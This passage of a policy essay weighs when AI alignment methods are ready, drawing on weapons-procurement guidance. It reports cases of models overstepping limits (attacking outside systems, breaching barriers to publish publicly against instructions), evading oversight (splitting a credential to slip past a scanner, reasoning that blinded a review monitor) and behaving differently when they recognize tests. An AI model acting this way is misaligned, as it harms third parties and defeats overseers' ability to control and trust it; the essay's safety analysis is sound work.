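Mythos 5 was the worst in both tests, and the newer Claude models did much better. But the rates for the same model differ so much between the tests that neither gives a reliable estimate of how often the model would cause harm in real use. Anthropic counted more kinds of action, and its testing program was designed to provoke bad behavior.

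The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. In AISI's runs, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test only 2 percent of the time, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. A model may behave well only because it recognizes that it is being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not say how much of the improvement came from better alignment.

In Anthropic's exercises, the newer models took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were fake, so some of those actions might not have occurred in a real system. But Mythos 5 had also said that real systems were fake, so Anthropic could not dismiss the results.

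### Alignment training left out of Mythos 5

Anthropic's pre-release alignment tests of Mythos 5 did not reveal misbehavior this serious. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of being real. Some of its models had shown milder recklessness and self-serving reasoning in earlier tests, so the company already knew about this type of fault.

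Anthropic had also prepared training exercises that might have helped. Each exercise made an ordinary task impossible and rewarded the model only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early examples of these exercises and another without them. The version without them did slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it.

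The company hesitated because it was unsure of the exercises' quality, had little evidence that they worked, and had weak evidence that they made the model lazy. It now thinks that leaving them out was probably a mistake and that the exercises were not particularly responsible for the laziness.

In a later experiment, Anthropic finished training a partly trained copy of Mythos 5 with a broader set of these exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the copy averaged about 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1. This is good evidence that the training helps in simulations, but it does not establish that the few early exercises would have prevented the incident. The two versions Anthropic originally compared also differed in another part of their training.

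Anthropic left out an alignment method partly because it was unproven, and used a less aligned model as a result. This mistake was almost the opposite of using an unproven method too soon. Anthropic had both versions of the model, so testing them on an impossible task with an open way out might have shown the difference before it chose.

### Repairs after the 2026 incidents

Anthropic extended its search to about 481 million records of its models' activity and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no other incident as serious. It has added impossible tasks to its pre-release tests, fixed or removed many flawed training exercises, and expanded its alignment training. It also agreed to give METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, wide access to records and staff for an initial eight weeks.

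One of Anthropic's systems for reviewing a model's activity afterwards would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The system flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about half. Anthropic has since introduced monitors that can stop a run in progress, and found that they reliably catch this kind of behavior.

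The incident most clearly delayed the testers. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests in response. It resumed most of its testing around October 1, about two months after detecting the problem. By then it had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. eWeek reports that Anthropic also paused some external cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's September assessment does not give the cost of the repairs or report that they delayed any model's release.

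## How the weapons and alignment cases compare

GAO's advice to weapons buyers applies to alignment methods only if the two kinds of development are alike in the ways that matter. The argument for applying it rests on four premises:

1. The realism of a demonstration is a good guide to how ready a method is.
2. Faults cost more to fix after a developer has committed to the method.
3. Commitment makes it harder to stop when problems appear.
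4. Whoever commits too early pays for it, so the penalty shows up in their own accounts.

Realism is harder to achieve with a language model than with a radio, and the premise about who pays is mostly false for AI.

### Tests that models recognize

Unlike a radio on a vibration rig, a language model might perform better because it is being tested, if it can distinguish a test from real use.

In *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues tried to train OpenAI models out of covert behavior, such as hiding relevant information from the people they work for. They taught the models to reason through written rules before acting. Covert behavior fell sharply in their tests, but the models could partly recognize that they were being tested, which may explain some of the improvement.

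Later research makes this worry more serious. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 read records of its own work and judge whether each came from a test or real use. It labeled as tests at least 98.9 percent of the runs in every group of conventional tests, including runs from Schoen and colleagues' suite, but only 5.38 percent of real conversations. It seems to have based most of its judgments on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

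A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about it while working. GPT-5.2 identified the situation as a test in its written reasoning in 1.2 percent of runs in one group of alignment tests and 26.8 percent in another. However, it reasoned about how someone might be checking its work in more than 60 percent of runs in each group, compared with 0.12 percent of real conversations.

Other models can also tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on records of both. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The newest model from each of the three US companies in the study did best in its family. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no recognition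 of tests to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

It is less clear how recognition changes behavior. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, where a model working on a long task meets a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but a correct description of what the test measured improved its results a lot, and a wrong one made them much worse.

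An informal experiment on the forum LessWrong fits this result. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34 percent of runs. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior cut the rate to 7 percent. The same line cut the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. The line may have worked because it revealed what the test measured as well as that it was a test. The size of the effect is uncertain because the experiment took only a couple of days and the comparison used a single task.

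Developers do not always measure how awareness of a test affects a model's behavior in their own tests. Anthropic reported that in 43 percent of its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, evidence from inside the model linked this awareness to a specific choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gave little idea of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

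A model that recognizes a test can therefore look either safer or more dangerous than it is. Models can also be undecided about whether a scenario is real. In AISI's simulated hacking exercises, Järviniemi and colleagues found that, in a majority of runs, most models considered whether the internet services were simulated. Statements that the services were real and statements that they were fake often appeared in the same run.

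This matters for level 6 because the stresses that a relevant environment must reproduce may include the model's belief that its actions have real consequences. Schoen and colleagues' tests may have reproduced the temptation to act covertly but not that belief.

### Simulating real use

Williams and colleagues made tests harder to recognize by taking the openings of real ChatGPT conversations with an older model and having the new model write the next reply. The rate of test recognition was then at most 2.6 times the rate in real use, compared with about 18 times for conventional tests.

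The simulation also correctly predicted the direction of change 84 percent of the time for kinds of misbehavior whose frequency changed by at least half after a release. Its estimates of how often each kind occurred were generally within a factor of two to five. Overall, though, its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one.

Williams and colleagues' prediction was furthest off for "calculator hacking," in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. They think the prediction was wrong mainly because the simulated setting didn't match the real one closely enough. GAO anticipates this kind of problem in its guidance by asking programs to explain how a test environment differed from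 the operational one.

Simulation is hardest when a model can act on outside systems, because a realistic test needs realistic responses from those systems. Letting an unreleased model use the real ones would risk the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another model generate the responses, with access to the relevant code and to records of past responses. A model asked to pick out the real run chose the simulated one 49.5 percent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes two other techniques. One has a copy of the model under test suggest how to make the simulation more convincing, and the other runs the test inside the kind of software that coding models normally use. The two techniques worked better together than either did alone.

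A readiness grade can therefore depend partly on how realistic the test is, provided the grade also accounts for how easily models recognize that they are being tested. Li and colleagues recommend reporting how easily models recognize a test alongside safety test results.

### Readiness scales for machine learning

Several researchers have adapted NASA's scale to machine learning. An early version, in Lavin and colleagues' *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2021), has ten levels, from 0 to 9, and a formal review at each step. A system can move back down the scale when a problem appears, and its overall level is that of its least mature part.

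*RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026) combines this scale with two others. Its nine levels depend mainly on where the system has been tested. Level 5 requires real data from the intended use. Level 7 requires a working prototype in real conditions, such as a pilot or a beta program. Level 9 requires a record of sustained use, and the developers must be monitoring the system for declining performance.

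OpenAI's faulty GPT-4o update would probably have reached level 7, GAO's standard for a mature technology, because a small number of ChatGPT users tried it before the release. OpenAI still withdrew it within days of releasing it. The test conditions were realistic, but user approval was a poor measure for detecting flattery. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues more generally that figures such as clicks and retention can show whether a product serves the company's goals but not whether it serves the user's.

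Grading a technology by its least mature part would have helped with InstructGPT, because the grade for the full method would have had to reflect the trial-and-error stage, which OpenAI's beta had not tested.

Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, come closer to grading alignment itself. They propose that a military AI system should have to meet a minimum standard in five areas before use: alignment with its commanders' goals, ethical limits and rules of engagement; justified confidence; governance; data; and the readiness of the people who will use it. To test alignment, testers would put the system through varied scenarios and fail it if it took a forbidden action. Vasquez and colleagues report that in case studies of a framework with the same five areas, commercial products at readiness level 9 could score as low as 1.

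Browne and Bailey accept that testing cannot guarantee alignment. If a system completes 1,000 independent scenarios without a violation, its true violation rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3 percent, and that limit applies only to situations like those tested.

Their proposal covers narrow systems, such as target-recognition software, and grades a complete system rather than the method used to align it. A method might pass in one model and fail in a more capable one, much as a proven radio can drop several readiness levels when a program puts it to a new use. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* similarly warns that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones.

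GAO's usual remedy for an immature technology, leaving it out until it's ready, is also less safe for alignment. If a new sensor isn't ready, a program can use an older one and accept a less capable weapon. If a developer leaves out a new alignment method, the model may be just as capable but less well aligned, as may have happened when Anthropic left some of its training exercises out of Claude Mythos 5. A ban on unproven methods could therefore make the model worse, so a readiness rule for alignment should allow for delaying the model itself.

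### Fixing a fault after release

Software differs most from hardware in how much work a late repair takes. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the previous version of GPT-4o. The Joint Strike Fighter's designers could not fix its weight problem by returning to an earlier version, so they had to rework the wing and fuselage.

But restoring an old model doesn't correct the training that produced the fault, and the fault can pass to later models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 percent after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and rose again with GPT-5.4. OpenAI eventually traced the increase to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had unintentionally rewarded metaphors about creatures.

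The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7 percent of those mentions of goblins, and the habit still spread to replies without that personality. OpenAI reuses some of its models' output as training examples, so a phrase rewarded in one stage of training can become more common in the next. Researchers who searched the training examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

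OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered its training examples. But GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time OpenAI found the cause. The new model had the habit too, and OpenAI added an instruction to avoid it to Codex, its coding tool.

Mentions of goblins are easy to count, and users complained about the model's odd manner. A tendency to deceive could spread in the same way and be much harder to find. The instruction in Codex is also like a temporary repair to a finished aircraft, because it suppresses the symptom in one product without changing the model.

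This partly supports the idea that late repairs cost more, but OpenAI does not say what it cost to find or fix the fault. There is no basis for applying the weapons experts' tenfold figure to alignment. Repairs are probably cheap if the fault affects one model and developers can restore another, and more expensive if later models have learned from its output or customers have built products around its behavior.

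### Pressure to continue

In the 1990s, a weapons manager who paused to finish a technology could lose the program's funding. AI developers have no such budget rule, but they face pressure from competitors. In 2025, a researcher argued on Anthropic's alignment blog that competition, weak regulation and the benefits of advanced AI mean developers can't count on being able to wait until they have solved alignment. The post is good evidence of how someone inside the industry saw the pressure, but it doesn't measure the effect on any particular release.

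Williams and colleagues studied four GPT-5-series models in use between August 2025 and March 2026, which means OpenAI introduced a new one every two or three months. At that rate, at least one more model may appear during a four-month investigation. OpenAI began training GPT-5.5 before it had explained the goblins, just as the F-35 went into production before flight tests had shown whether the design worked.

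This overlap does not prove competitive pressure. Goblins were a poor reason to delay a model, and OpenAI might have started training GPT-5.5 at the same time without any competitors. OpenAI also withdrew the GPT-4o update and paused internal use of a later model when the problems were more serious. To test the premise properly, researchers would need to know when developers had planned to release each model, what problems they knew about and why they kept or changed the date. GAO can do this for weapons because programs have official schedules.

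### Who pays for an early start

When a weapons program runs over budget, the Defense Department has to find more money or buy fewer weapons. Taxpayers and soldiers ultimately bear the consequences, but the overrun appears in the program's budget, where GAO can measure it.

Much of the harm from a badly aligned model never appears in the developer's accounts. The flattering version of GPT-4o affected its users, and the Claude models in the 2026 security tests attacked organizations that had no connection to Anthropic. Restoring the old version of GPT-4o took very little work, so that work is a poor measure of how serious the failure was.

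Some effects are also irreversible. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was competing to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions were to post them publicly on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the barriers around it, then published its method.

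OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 submitted during a test. The leak seems to have harmed nobody. If the model had published a password or a way to attack a common program, closing the page would not have contained that either.

OpenAI acknowledges that AI failures could extend to the "irrecoverable loss of human thriving." A developer's expected repair costs reflect almost none of that risk, so the developer may have too little financial reason to wait.

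### The case for learning from use

The best argument for using an alignment method early is that some conditions exist only in real use. Testers can imitate a customer's request, but they can't foresee everything that millions of customers will ask a model or connect it to. OpenAI bases its policy of "iterative deployment" on this idea and holds that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety." It releases gradually more capable models, learns from how people use them and applies the lessons to the next model.

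The strongest support for this argument is the internal model that leaked its contest method. OpenAI had trained the model to work alone for very long periods, but its existing tests dated from when models gave up sooner. During limited use by employees, the model did things those tests had not revealed. In one case, a security scanner blocked it from using a login credential, so it split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while its program was running, which kept the full credential hidden from the scanner.

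OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It found that the model was worse at remembering instructions during long tasks and trained it to remember them better. It also added a monitor that follows a whole task and can interrupt it, because individual steps may look harmless. When researchers replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

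This resembles the reasoning behind GAO's exception for satellites. In one respect AI developers have a better case for an exception, because they can watch a model in use and switch it off, while a satellite's builders usually can't bring it back for repair.

In another respect, AI developers need the exception less. They can let 50 employees use a model before 500 million customers do, and they can simulate much of its normal traffic beforehand. A satellite program can't launch part of a satellite first. The satellite exception therefore supports limited use of a model after the best available tests, but it is a weak argument for releasing one to everyone.

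Limited use can also miss rare failures, which may not occur until many people are using the model. Suppose a dangerous failure happens once in every 10 million conversations. A trial of one million conversations would have about a 10 percent chance of including such a failure, while a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten every day.

The policy can also shift the burden of proof. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, argued that the company's statement favored releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). GAO had a similar complaint about the Joint Strike Fighter, where officials accepted unsolved problems because there was a plan to solve them later. With its long-running model, OpenAI paused without waiting for a disaster, which partly answers the criticism, but the model had already reached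 outsiders by then.

### When waiting is worth it

A simple inequality brings these considerations together. Waiting for more tests is worth the cost if

W < p × d × (R + H).

W is the loss from waiting, including the cost of the tests and any benefits users miss in the meantime. The method has a serious fault with probability p, and the extra tests would find it with probability d. R is the additional cost of repairing the fault after release instead of before, and H is the harm the fault does to other people before it is repaired.

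In an invented example, a method has a 10 percent chance of a serious fault, and extra tests would find half of such faults. A late repair would cost an additional $20 million, and the harm to others would be $100 million. Waiting for the tests would avoid an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.5 × $120 million, or $6 million, so waiting is worthwhile if it costs $4 million.

A developer that ignored the harm to others would put the benefit of waiting at 0.1 × 0.5 × $20 million, or $1 million, and would release the model. Waiting would also not be worthwhile if models recognized the extra tests and behaved well in them. If this reduced the chance of finding a fault from 50 to 20 percent, the benefit would fall to $2.4 million, even with the harm included. Delay is worthwhile only when it produces useful evidence, which is why the six-month postponement of the Joint Strike Fighter's contract in 2001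 seems to have achieved so little.

The possibility of extreme harm changes the result greatly. If a fault could cause $10 billion of damage, tests that found half of such faults would be worth spending $4 million on, even if the chance of a fault were only 1 in 1,000.

A limited release is a third option. Suppose it costs $1 million and reveals 80 percent of faults while only 1 percent of users have the model. A fault found at that stage costs an additional $5 million to repair and has done $1 million of harm. The expected losses, including the cost of any delay, are as follows:

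| Choice | Harm grows with the number of users | One user is enough to cause the full harm |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | $12 million | $12 million |
| Wait for more tests | $10 million | $10 million |
| Limited release first | $3.9 million | $11.8 million |

In this example, the limited release is clearly the best choice for a fault like flattery, which does more damage as more people use the model. But waiting is better than a limited release for a fault like the one that led Mythos 5 to attack outsiders, where a single run could do serious damage. The case for learning from use is therefore stronger for chatbots that only talk than for models that can act on other people's computers.

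The real values are mostly unknown. GAO could compare the readiness of a few dozen weapons programs with their later costs. The closest AI dataset is from Williams and colleagues, who compared forecasts of misbehavior with what happened after several releases. But they did not grade the readiness of the alignment methods or record how much work the faults later required. The readiness scales do not fill this gap either, since Vasquez and colleagues, for example, tried theirs on graduate theses.

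None of these studies links an alignment method's readiness at release to later rework. Developers could start collecting this data by recording the most realistic test each method had passed by release and the staff time they later spent on repairs. The comparison could still mislead, because the most capable models may have both the least tested methods and the hardest faults to fix, much as the most ambitious weapons tend to start with the least mature technology.
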